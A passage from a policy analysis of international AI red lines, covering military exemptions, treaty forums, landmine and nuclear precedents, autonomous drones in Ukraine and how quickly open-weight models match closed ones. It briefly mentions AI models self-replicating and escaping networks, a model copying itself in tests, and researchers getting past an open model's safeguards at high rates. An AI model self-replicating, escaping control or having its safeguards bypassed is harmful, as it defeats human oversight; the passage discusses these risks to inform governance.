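AFPI, a conservative think tank that filed a brief for the government, argues that a supplier should not have "a private veto over lawful operations". On this view, officials who answer to voters should make decisions about war. This is a serious objection to letting companies set the limits, and Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions. But the objection is about who should write the rules, so it is not a reason for a legislature or a treaty to leave autonomous weapons and mass surveillance unregulated.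 Rules from either would apply to every supplier.

### Whether an exemption would empty a red line

A national security exemption would weaken some red lines more than others. The ban on biological and chemical weapons would remain, because the existing conventions would still bind armed forces. But the new duties for AI models would not cover the government laboratories best equipped to misuse those models.

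An exemption from a red line on self-replication would be harder to defend, because the danger does not depend on who built the model or why. A copy that escaped from a military network could spread as far as one from a company, and might spread further if its developers had trained it to break into computers.

Because private companies build the most advanced models, a treaty that exempted the military could still cover most of the danger, but only if the exemption were narrow. If it applied only to models used "exclusively" for military purposes, a model that a company sells to both the army and the public would stay within the treaty. An exemption for anything "related to" national security would let a government describe a company's largest training run as a security matter and exempt it. Even the narrow version would leave out any model that a company built solely for the armed forces.

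An exemption also affects what rivals do. If China knew that American military laboratories were allowed to build models that American companies were not, it would expect the riskiest work to move to those laboratories and would have a strong reason to start its own exempt programme. The United States would reason the same way about China.

Defenders of exemptions say that the major powers will not sign any agreement without them. The record on AI partly supports this claim. The United States signed the Council of Europe's convention on the day it opened for signature, and no state forced a vote on the UN's non-military resolutions. The autonomous weapons talks, which cannot exempt the military, have met resistance from the United States and Russia for years.

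The biological and chemical weapons conventions, by contrast, do not exempt the military, and the United States, Russia and China have all joined both. But the United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before either convention existed, and in 1990 it agreed with the Soviet Union to destroy most of both countries' chemical weapons. The two powers were largely giving up weapons they had already decided they could do without. Joining did not guarantee compliance either, since the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after joining the biological weapons convention.

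The major powers might accept a red line without an exemption if it forbids something their armed forces don't want. Loss of control is the most promising case, because commanders don't want a system that ignores an order to stop. Self-replication would be more contentious. Stuxnet, a computer worm that experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010 and then spread to computers in other countries. An intelligence agency might value an AI model that could spread and adapt in the same way, and its government would then resist a ban.

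A treaty with a broad exemption could still be worth signing to regulate companies. But it would not be a red line in the campaign's sense, because governments would reserve the right to do what they forbid others to do.

### Narrower drafting

Negotiators could protect military secrets without exempting military conduct from a treaty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a short-notice inspection of another member's site, including a military base. The host may cover sensitive equipment, remove papers and log off computers, but it must let the inspectors in and make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying. An AI treaty could similarly let a state hide a model's design while requiring it to show that the model runs on isolated machines.

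ECNL (2023) took another alternative from human rights law while the Council of Europe was still negotiating its convention. Treaties such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights let governments restrict some rights for national security, but only by law and only as far as necessary and proportionate. A government using such a clause would have to justify each restriction. This approach suits duties such as publishing test results, but it suits a prohibition less well because a government could argue that releasing a self-replicating model was proportionate in an emergency.

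The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a cleaner solution for emergencies than an exemption. A member can withdraw on 90 days' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and it has to explain what those events are. Other governments then know that the state is no longer bound, whereas they might never find out that it had used an exemption.

The treaty on self-replication sketched earlier could combine these ideas in an additional article:

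> Articles 1 and 2 apply to armed forces and intelligence agencies. A state may withhold technical details of a system that it uses only for national defence. Officials outside the agency that runs the system must carry out the required tests, and the state must report any copy that leaves its networks without authorisation.

This article would stop an agency from releasing a model to spread through foreign computers, so some governments would reject it for the reason Stuxnet illustrates. Governments that joined could keep their models' designs and missions secret. A similar clause in a treaty on biological risks could let the defence ministry use its pathogen model for protective research, provided auditors with security clearance could read the query logs.

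Each government would still check itself, as it does when it reviews new weapons. Outsiders would find it very difficult to detect a secret laboratory that misused its pathogen model. An escaped model would be harder to hide, because copies could turn up on other countries' computers, and a government that had not reported the escape would have to explain why.

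## Consensus forums and treaties made without the major powers

The consensus rule keeps the major powers in the talks but gives each of them a veto. Without it, a majority of states can write a stronger treaty, but the major powers may ignore it. Campaigners for AI red lines face the same choice, and they would lose more if the major powers stayed out, because two countries dominate advanced AI.

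### What consensus cost and what it bought

At the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026, a clear majority initially backed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how that mandate was weakened. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared in the draft as an alternative to "negotiate". An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" then replaced the protocol. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three neither remained in the text.

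The members finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, gave Deen much the same account.

Supporters of consensus can point out that Russia and the United States are still taking part. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", ABC News reported. The CCW's 1996 protocol on landmines is a better argument for consensus. It restricts mines without banning them, for example by requiring anti-personnel mines to be detectable. Campaigners thought it far too weak, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan all joined it. None of them joined the full ban that other governments negotiated the following year.

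### Three treaties made by majorities

Governments have left a blocked consensus forum to ban a weapon three times since the 1990s:

| Treaty | Route out | Start of talks to adoption | Members | Notable states outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty | Canada invited willing states after the CCW failed to agree on a ban | October 1996 to September 1997 | 162 | China, India, Russia, United States |
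| Convention on Cluster Munitions | Norway launched separate talks after the CCW declined to negotiate | February 2007 to May 2008 | About 110 | China, India, Russia, United States |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | The General Assembly voted to open talks after a Non-Proliferation Treaty conference failed | December 2016 to July 2017 | 74 in late 2025 | All nine nuclear-armed states |

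The nuclear talks were quick partly because governments had spent years preparing for them, including at three conferences in 2013 and 2014 on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons.

Only governments that had endorsed a declaration committing them to a treaty could participate fully in the landmine and cluster munitions talks, though others could observe. All three negotiations allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority, according to Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022). Governments never had to use this rule in the landmine talks, but it limited what a powerful state could obtain. The United States joined the final round and asked for a geographic exception, looser definitions and reservations that would have delayed the treaty's entry into force. The other governments refused, and the US did not sign. Under the CCW's consensus rule, it could have blocked the whole text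 until it got its exception.

In the nuclear talks, 122 states voted for the final text, the Netherlands voted against it, and Singapore abstained. Under a consensus rule, the Dutch objection alone would have prevented the treaty.

The treaties also differ in how many states with the weapon took part in the talks. More than half of the states that stockpiled cluster munitions joined the talks on banning them, as did two-thirds of the producers and users. No nuclear-armed state attended the talks on banning nuclear weapons.

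### How the states outside behaved

The landmine ban has had its clearest effects on its own members. They have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and the number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), a newsletter article that draws on the campaign's annual Landmine Monitor. Some major holdouts kept laying mines after the ban. Russia used them in Chechnya in 1999 and 2000, and India and Pakistan mined long stretches of their border in 2001 and 2002, so the article is too generous when it says that the major holdouts largely avoided using mines for years.

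The United States fits the claim better, since it hardly used anti-personnel mines after the 1991 Gulf War. But in November 2024 it decided to send some to Ukraine (Human Rights Watch, 2025). The latest Landmine Monitor found new mine use by Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, about 84% of them civilians.

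The record on cluster munitions is similar. By 2022, members of the convention banning them had destroyed 99% of their declared stocks, and there were no reports of any member using the weapons after the convention was adopted. Human Rights Watch thought that many of the 47 countries that had stocks but had not joined were phasing them out. In 2016 the last American manufacturer, Textron, announced that it would stop making them, partly because political opposition had made it hard to get foreign sales approved. Then Russia and Ukraine, which had not joined the convention, both used cluster munitions in their war, and in 2023 the United States, which had not joined either, began supplying them to Ukraine.

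There is little sign that the nuclear ban has restrained any nuclear-armed state. SIPRI estimates that China had about 270 warheads in 2017, when governments adopted the ban, and about 600 in 2025.

States that did not join the bans on mines and cluster munitions seem to have held back from using these weapons mainly when they had little need of them. The bans probably made the weapons more embarrassing to use and harder to sell, but embarrassment did little to deter their use once a large war had started.

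### The withdrawals since 2025

The war in Ukraine has also led some members to leave, citing the threat from Russia. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions convention. Lithuania, Estonia and Latvia left the landmine treaty that December, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls the landmine treaty exits the largest number from a humanitarian disarmament treaty.

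Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a country at war remains bound by the landmine treaty until the war ends. It instead announced that it was suspending the treaty, which Landmine Monitor (2025) calls unlawful.

Membership has barely changed, falling from 166 to 162 even with Lebanon joining. But the countries that left were among those with the strongest military reasons to want mines. They had accepted the ban while a neighbour outside it seemed unlikely to attack, and they left when an attack seemed more likely. Members of a ban on self-replicating AI could face the same pressure to leave if a rival's intelligence service used such a system against one of them.

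### Whether to take autonomous weapons elsewhere

In 2022 Human Rights Watch proposed moving the talks on autonomous weapons to the General Assembly or to a stand-alone conference like the ones on mines and cluster munitions. Participants would commit to a binding treaty at the start and decide by vote if they had to. Some states that wanted a treaty worried privately that moving would look like bad faith while they had proposals before the CCW. The organisation replied that talks could continue in both forums at once, and that the GGE, in its own guiding principles, had described the CCW as "an appropriate framework" rather than the only one.

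Others doubted that a treaty made outside the UN would have as much authority, but in 2022 the landmine treaty had 164 members and the CCW only 126.

Russia objects to any second forum, including the General Assembly. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) argues that parallel talks would undermine the GGE, and that the GGE already includes all the key states and balances humanitarian concerns against defence interests. Russia has obvious reasons to prefer a forum where it has a veto, but governments without its record of obstruction also want to keep the talks there. *India’s Explanation of Vote* (2025), from India's Permanent Mission to the UN, still calls the CCW "the appropriate forum".

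Even the governments keenest on a treaty have so far kept working through the CCW. In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked it for 25 days of negotiations in 2027, according to Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). Two weeks later 163 states voted in New York for a resolution that urged the CCW to negotiate but did not open talks in the General Assembly. The same five states opposed it as the year before, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). Rauf expects the supporters to go elsewhere only if the next two years in Geneva produce nothing useful.

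The most serious objection to these treaties is that the major powers are absent. Human Rights Watch correctly argues that the nuclear-armed states' absence from the nuclear talks removed opposition to ambitious provisions, but it also meant that no participant had nuclear weapons to give up. The loss would be smaller for autonomous weapons, because many countries can build or buy armed drones. A treaty among 100 such countries would restrict many armies and arms companies even if Russia and the United States never signed.

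### How much AI a treaty would cover without the United States and China

Advanced AI is much more concentrated than drones. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable AI models from American organisations in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from Europe. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States hosted about 75% of the computing power in its sample of AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. These shares are rough because the sample covered only 10% to 20% of the world total and companies have built many data centres since.

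On those figures, a treaty that every country except the United States and China joined would cover about 10% of the computing power. Adding China would raise the share to 25%, and adding the United States instead would raise it to 85%. Under the landmine treaty, minefields in Croatia or Mozambique could be cleared whether or not the United States joined, but a ban on training certain models does almost nothing if all the companies able to train them are outside it.

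Some duties would still be useful. Members could require their own cloud companies to remove copies of a model that had escaped from an American AI developer, and could control the laboratory supplies needed to act on a chatbot's advice about a pathogen. These measures would limit the damage from an escape or misuse but would do little to prevent either.

### American and Chinese positions

The Trump administration opposes international control of AI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over the technology. He repeated the point at the AI summit in India in February 2026. Late in 2025 the US was one of five states that voted against a resolution on military AI, which passed with 167 votes, according to the United Nations. Although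 the resolution only arranged for more discussion, the American delegation warned that it "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, the Arms Control Association reported.

The administration has been more open to international action on biological weapons. President Trump told the General Assembly in September 2025 that his government would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using an AI verification system. This suggests that a red line on weapons of mass destruction has the best chance of American support, although Trump did not offer to restrict AI models.

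China speaks much more favourably about international rules. In July 2025 it published an action plan on AI governance that gives the UN the central role, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably headquartered in Shanghai. The plan calls for common standards and safety frameworks but contains no binding prohibition on any kind of model. China did not oppose or abstain on the 2025 resolution on military AI, but it abstained on the paragraph about negotiating rules for autonomous weapons. It would probably join a treaty of general principles, but it is much less likely to accept strict limits on its own developers while American ones remain free of them.

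The United States and China have agreed on a limit before. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was not binding and had no means of verification, but the two leaders reached it without a UN forum of either kind.

### Influencing the two powers from outside

Supporters of a treaty among willing states argue that it could still change what American and Chinese companies do, most simply by stigmatising the forbidden systems. Landmines leave victims whom campaigners can photograph, and weapons inspectors can identify the remains of a cluster bomb. It would be harder to stigmatise a model that can copy itself, because it may run for months in a data centre without anyone outside the company knowing. Stigma would work better against releasing such a model in public, or against a company that had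 already caused an accident. AI companies care about their reputations with customers and staff, but they expect these systems to be far more valuable than cluster munitions were to Textron, which had few buyers left.

Treaty members can also withhold something more tangible, access to their markets. The 1987 Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that had not joined, which gave those countries a reason to join. An AI treaty could close its members' markets to developers that cross a red line, much as the scientists in Beijing proposed in 2024. The European Union alone has about 450 million people, and American companies already adapt products to its laws.

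Developers can also decline to sell in member countries. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its models from the EU because of regulatory uncertainty. Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year in profit, $5 billion of it in member countries. It would comply with a rule that cost it $1 billion a year, such as independent testing, but it would give up the $5 billion rather than abandon a new generation of models worth more than that. Members can therefore use market access to secure moderate safeguards more easily than to secure an outright ban, and it gives them no direct control over models that a company uses only internally. The US government might also retaliate. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory.

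A few smaller countries have more control over the supply of chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory, and Japanese companies supply essential materials. If these countries joined a treaty and sold only to buyers that respected its red lines, they could slow AI development in the United States and China. The effect would take years, because chips already in data centres would keep working.

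But the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are among the countries least likely to confront Washington. All three rely on American military protection. The Netherlands cast the only vote against the nuclear ban, and Japan and South Korea abstained in 2025 on the two-tier approach to autonomous weapons. ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives the US government some control over where they go. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, is not a UN member and would have difficulty joining a treaty. So far governments have used their leverage over the chip supply mostly at American request, to keep advanced chips and equipment from China.

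### Waiting for named states to join

Negotiators could write a strict treaty by majority vote and have it bind nobody until the United States and China have joined. No member would then have to restrain itself while those two did not. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty works this way. India blocked it in a consensus forum in 1996, so supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But it takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and 30 years later it is still not in force. China and the United States have signed without ratifying, India never signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

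The treaty has still been useful. Its organisation runs a worldwide network of stations that can detect nuclear explosions, and in the 25 years after India and Pakistan tested in 1998, North Korea was the only country known to have tested. But the established nuclear powers had already tested enough to maintain their weapons without further explosions. AI developers are far from a comparable point, and no network of sensors can detect a forbidden training run from abroad.

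A treaty could instead take effect when its members host a certain share of the world's AI computing power. The Montreal Protocol had a similar rule, requiring members to account for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. On Epoch AI's figures, an 80% threshold would require the United States but not China. Only a threshold above 85% would require both. Either country could then block the treaty from taking effect, but neither could use that veto to weaken the text, as Russia did with its veto in Geneva.

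## Prohibition after systems are in wide use

If a treaty depends on particular countries joining, it may be delayed for decades while armies and companies keep adopting the technology. Campaigners often argue that this adoption makes a ban harder to agree on. Once a weapon has helped an army in battle, the army's government knows what it would be giving up. Governments and investors put money into factories and training, and the manufacturers and officers who depend on that money lobby to protect it. Soldiers get used to the weapon, so nobody has to justify using it any more. Eventually the parts and know-how are so common that a ban would have to bind thousands of producers. Much the same could happen with AI as customers, rather than soldiers, get used to it.

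Acting early has its own problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, a government can change its course easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people rely on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was lead in petrol. Refineries and engine makers had built their products around it before governments acted on the health risks. He advised governments to favour choices they could easily reverse if they turned out to be wrong.

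### Blinding lasers and chemical weapons

The CCW's members banned blinding lasers in October 1995, before any army had used them widely. Sweden and Switzerland had raised the issue in the 1980s, and the ICRC had held expert meetings on it from 1989. By 1995 a Chinese state company was advertising a portable laser that could damage eyes, and the US Army was close to producing one too. In September 1995 the Pentagon renounced weapons designed to blind people, and a few weeks later it cancelled the Army's laser. The United States, Russia, China and India have joined the ban.

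The ban on blinding lasers required armies to give up very little, so its timing may not fully explain its success. It covers only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, so armies kept the lasers they use to measure distances and mark targets, and they could still use other weapons against enemy soldiers.

Early bans on more useful weapons have failed. In 1899 a conference in The Hague banned projectiles whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. Germany had accepted the ban, but in April 1915 it released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres, and before long both sides were firing gas shells. The same conference placed a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. When governments tried to renew that ban in 1907, aircraft looked more promising, and France, Germany and Russia did not sign.

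Gas killed roughly 90,000 people in the First World War and injured about a million more. In 1925 governments banned its use in war, but they did not ban making or storing it, and many reserved the right to retaliate with gas. Iraq used chemical weapons on a large scale against Iran in the 1980s. Governments did not agree on a full ban until 1993, 78 years after the gas attack at Ypres, and the United States finished destroying its declared stockpile only in July 2023.

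Wide use therefore does not rule out a ban, as the landmine treaty also shows, but it delayed the ban on chemical weapons and made it expensive. A weapon's military value seems to matter more than the timing of a ban. Gas drifted with the wind, masks reduced its effect, and an enemy could use it in return, so the major powers eventually decided they could do without it. Autonomy has fewer such drawbacks. It is also software inside drones that armies will keep anyway, so it is harder to single out for a ban than a laser or a gas shell.

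### Autonomy in the war in Ukraine

News reports about "AI drones" often combine functions that a treaty would treat very differently:

| Function | Who picks the specific target | Use in the war |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control by radio or fibre-optic cable | The pilot, who steers until impact | Common on both sides |
| Navigation aids, such as matching camera images to a stored map | A person, before launch | Russian drones and cruise missiles, among others |
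| Terminal guidance | The pilot, who locks on to an object and lets software steer the last stretch | Large-scale Ukrainian use since 2025 |
| Autonomous target selection | Software | Reported in some Russian designs by December 2026 |

Only autonomous target selection clearly meets the GGE's definition of an autonomous weapon.

In early 2025, neither army could yet rely on AI guidance. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American think tank, reported that both had trouble getting machine-learning drones to work at the front and turned to fibre-optic drones instead. Footage from January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet drone lock on to an armoured vehicle and then veer away at the last minute.

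Terminal guidance then spread quickly. The military news site Trench Art reports that Ukraine's small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which pilots fly by watching video from the drone, were the first to get it on a large scale, in 2025. Longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026. The Strategist, an Australian security-policy site, credits such drones with helping to disrupt Russian supply lines more than 100 kilometres away.

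Guidance modules have clear military value because they keep a drone heading for the object its pilot clicked on, even if jamming cuts the video link. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company sells the modules for about $70, told the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* that they had raised one brigade's hit rate from 20% to 80%. At those rates, if a basic drone costs $500, adding a module would cut the average cost per hit from $2,500 to about $710. Azhnyuk has a commercial interest in the modules and the results were preliminary, but even a rise to 50% would more than halve the cost per hit.

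Autonomous target selection is much rarer. Ukrainian systems typically do not find, select and engage targets by themselves, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. In March 2026 the KSE Institute, part of the Kyiv School of Economics, described AI in Ukrainian defence as still mainly "human-in-the-loop", meaning that a person takes part in the decision. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told the Kyiv Independent that the software could distinguish a tank from a person but not a soldier from a civilian.

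Russia may have gone further. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that it struck Kyiv with autonomously guided drones on 2 December 2026. She adds that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, but this does not show that the drones used on Kyiv did so. Their guidance systems run on cheap parts such as the Raspberry Pi, a small computer popular with hobbyists, or a Chinese equivalent that costs about $100. No treaty could keep such parts from an army. Ivan Luzghin, a Ukrainian analyst she cites, believes Russia is using its daytime attacks on Kyiv to calibrate its AI guidance.

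Investment and organised interests have grown just as fast. Seven Ukrainian companies were making about 5,000 drones a year in 2022. By 2025 more than 500 were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. Kryzhanivska reports that Ukraine allocated around €30 billion for 2026 to buy 9 million drones. Private investors put about $129 million into Ukrainian defence technology companies in 2025, and the KSE Institute found that the largest investments went to AI and software.

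These figures cover drones of every kind, so they overstate the effect of a ban. Ukraine could accept a rule against autonomous target selection and keep nearly all of its drones, including those with terminal guidance. It is therefore probably not too late for such a rule, or for the narrower ban on targeting people that the ICRC wants. But an army with millions of camera-equipped drones could add target selection through a software update, and would have a strong reason to if jamming improved or it ran short of pilots.

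### American and Chinese programmes

Budgets in the United States and China are also hard to interpret. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but it reportedly delivered only hundreds by the deadline. In its 2026 budget request, the Pentagon listed autonomy as a separate category for the first time and asked for $13.4 billion. About $9.4 billion of that was for aircraft, including remotely operated ones, so the total is a poor measure of spending on weapons that choose their own targets.

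China publishes no comparable figure. Its official defence budget rose by 7.2% in 2025, to about 1.78 trillion yuan (roughly $245 billion). The military parade in Beijing that September included uncrewed aircraft, ground robots and large underwater drones, but no one can tell from a parade whether a person or software would pick their targets. Both countries are investing heavily in machines that could become autonomous weapons, and neither has published enough for outsiders to know how many already are.

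### Agents, internal models and downloadable models

How entrenched a frontier AI model becomes depends on how its developer releases it. Agents that companies sell to the public have the most users to defend them. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its coding agent alone was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year. These agents can also do longer tasks than before. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a "time horizon" of about 12 hours, meaning that it succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person that long.

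A government that banned such agents outright would face opposition from customers as well as the companies. It could still forbid developers to give an agent access to its own weights, since few customers need that. A developer could also change the agent overnight, because the agent runs on computers the developer owns or rents. In Collingridge's terms, selling access to a model is a fairly reversible decision.

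Models that a company keeps for its own staff have no outside customers, so a ban on them should meet less resistance, but governments know the least about these models. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had performed at gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and said it would not release anything that capable for several months. Public test scores may therefore lag well behind the capabilities of companies' internal models. Internal models can become entrenched too, because a company that uses one for research will not want to give it up and fall behind its rivals.

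Even a restricted release can create opponents of a later ban. In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyber exploits autonomously, and gave it only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), an Anthropic publication, reports that they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Those defenders would have good reason to oppose a ban on models with such cyber capabilities.

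Downloadable models are the hardest to control, because nobody can recall the copies. Within about five months of Anthropic's announcement, the Chinese company Zhipu AI released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that also builds such exploits. Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but a US government testing centre also assessed GLM-5.3 and ranked it first among open-weight models for cyber ability. Senior people from Zhipu had signed the 2024 Beijing statement, which listed cyberattacks among its red lines.

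Open models also have defenders whose interest in them is unrelated to hacking. Mozilla, which favours open models, describes a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that builds its own speech models and farmers in East Africa who use phones to diagnose disease in cassava. Mozilla also reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

### How long a capability ban could be enforced

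A ban on a dangerous ability is easiest to enforce while every model that has it runs on computers controlled by a few companies, because governments can give orders to those companies. After someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model, governments would have to police everyone with suitable hardware. The time available to put a ban in place is therefore roughly the time the best open models take to match the best closed ones.

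Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this gap on a general index of AI ability. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. But Moonshot had published Kimi's weights on 4 November, when the gap was 64 days, so 64 days is the better guide to how long governments had. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

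Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability on 1 January, tests confirm it by the end of the month, and the US government uses the emergency powers in the proposed FRONTIER Act. A provisional order would run until 17 March and a final one until mid-June. If open models were 64 days behind closed ones, anyone could download an equally capable model from 6 March, before the provisional order expired. If they were 93 days behind, the date would be 4 April. In either case, the American developer would still be under orders to keep its model switched off, while its customers and any criminals could use the downloadable one.

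Other estimates give governments somewhat longer. Epoch AI found that open models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis by Barry, found a gap of six to seven months in cyber ability. Mozilla estimated a gap of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. By its figures, that length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That may not happen, because open-weight developers probably learn a good deal from the closed models they are trying to match.

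A period of internal use would give regulators more time to act before open models caught up, but only if the developer told the government about the new ability. For example, a company might use a model internally for four months before releasing it, and open models might match it three months after the release. Regulators would then have seven months if they were told at the start, but only three if they learned of the ability on release day.

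Even seven months is too short to negotiate a treaty and bring it into force. The UN conference on the nuclear ban agreed its text in under four months, between March and July 2017, but the treaty did not enter into force until January 2021. A treaty on AI capabilities would have to be in force before any model had the forbidden ability. This raises Collingridge's problem again, because governments would be banning something before anyone had seen it do harm, and people might turn out to value it.

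These estimates assume that the ban doesn't cover open-weight developers. The difference between Kimi and Ergo roughly shows how much China's participation would matter. If no Chinese company had published its weights, the best open model on 3 December would have been 177 days behind instead of 93, assuming that no other country had a better one. If both countries stopped companies from publishing models above an agreed level, the window could last much longer, until somebody leaked the weights or a developer elsewhere caught up. This would also follow Collingridge's advice, since publishing weights is the least reversible thing a developer can do with a model.

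Some enforcement would remain possible after a release. The largest open models need expensive servers, so governments could ask cloud companies not to run them. This would not work for small models like the one that copied itself in the Fudan tests. Governments could still punish people who deliberately set a model loose or used it to attack someone, because bans on such acts do not depend on keeping the ability scarce. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on Raschka's index, so a limit set above Kimi's level could still keep the next set of abilities from becoming public.

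### Visible harm and public support

The history of chemical weapons also supports the opposite conclusion, that bans become possible when people see the damage the weapons cause. Governments agreed on the 1925 ban after gas had injured soldiers from most of the countries involved. On this view, governments are unlikely to accept strict AI red lines until there is a serious accident, and growing use makes such an accident more likely.

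Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September after warnings about rogue AI agents, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Eighty-six per cent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. An October poll reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) found that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

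It is less clear that concern rose that autumn. Quinnipiac found that 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares Pew Research Center surveys that show a clearer rise over a longer period. In 2021, about twice as many people were more concerned than excited about AI as were more excited than concerned. By June 2026, the ratio was more than five to one, although Pew had changed the question slightly.

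Polls show more support for regulation than for prohibition. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. More people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about autonomous agents doing it (33%). This suggests that the public would more readily support a red line on weapons of mass destruction than one on self-replication.

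Worry about AI also does not necessarily decide elections. Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that voters' main priorities before the November midterms were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war. The parties may also be diverging on AI risk. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of liberals concerned about that outcome had risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives had barely changed, from 45% to 44%. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the US Senate, so it could not pass on the votes of one party.

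Waiting for a disaster to prompt a ban would also work less well for AI than it did for poison gas. After banning chemical weapons and landmines, governments could burn the nerve agents and dig up the mines. They cannot collect every copy of a published model, so if public anger after an accident led to a ban, it might prevent the release of the next model without removing the one that caused the harm from use.

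## Deadlines and partial agreements

Campaigners who don't want to wait for a disaster have tried to create urgency by setting a deadline. The UN Secretary-General and the ICRC asked for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, and the Global Call asked for AI red lines by the end of that year. Governments missed the weapons deadline and will almost certainly miss the AI one. But in the weapons talks, the approaching deadline helped produce an agreed text and then a new mandate.

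### What makes a deadline work

A deadline gets a subject onto the agenda because officials have to prepare a position by then. It makes delay visible, since without one a government can keep describing talks as progressing. It also gives dissatisfied governments a point at which to move together to another forum, as they did over landmines.

None of this matters much unless someone loses something when the date is missed. Suppose a major military power expects to lose 10 units of military advantage under binding rules. If it blocks them, the other states might write a treaty without it, and it would lose 3 units through embarrassment and reduced exports. It will block the rules even if it is certain that the others will write their own treaty. A smaller arms exporter might lose only 2 units under binding rules but 6 from an outside treaty, because its customers would join. It should accept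 the rules once it thinks the chance of an outside treaty is above one in three.

In a forum that decides by majority, winning over exporters like this could be enough. The CCW decides by consensus, so missing a deadline there has to put at risk something that the most resistant government values. For Russia and the United States, one such thing is the CCW itself, because if it looked useless, other governments would have more reason to take the subject to a forum without vetoes.

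### The appeal and the GGE's last year

In their joint appeal of 5 October 2023, António Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, asked governments to open negotiations on a binding instrument and conclude them by 2026. Neither could penalise a government for missing the deadline, but it fitted the CCW's calendar, which had a Review Conference due at the end of 2026. Six weeks after the appeal, the convention's members told the GGE to report to that conference.

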